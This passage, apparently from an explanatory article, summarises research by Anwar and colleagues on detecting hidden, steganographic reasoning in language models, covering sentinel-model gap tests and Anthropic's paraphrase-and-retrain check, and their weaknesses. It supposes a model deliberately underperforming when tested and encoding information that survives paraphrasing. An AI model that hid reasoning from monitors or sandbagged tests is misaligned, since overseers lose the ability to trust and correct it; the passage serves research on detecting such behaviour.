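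Anwar and colleagues point out that the measured scores may not be the best either model can achieve. If the sentinel is less capable or has poor instructions, ordinary reasoning can look steganographic. They suggest trying several sentinels, since a gap that remains with very capable ones is stronger evidence of a code. A receiver that realises it is being tested could also perform badly on purpose to reduce the gap.

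The AI company Anthropic has used a different check for hidden reasoning. The company had one model paraphrase another model's reasoning, then trained two copies of a base model, one on the original and one on the paraphrase. If the copy trained on the original performs better, the wording may have contained hidden information. Anwar and colleagues note that the paraphrase might also have dropped an ordinary step in the argument, which would produce the same result. Equal performance doesn't rule out a hidden code, because the code might survive paraphrasing or the base model might fail to learn it.
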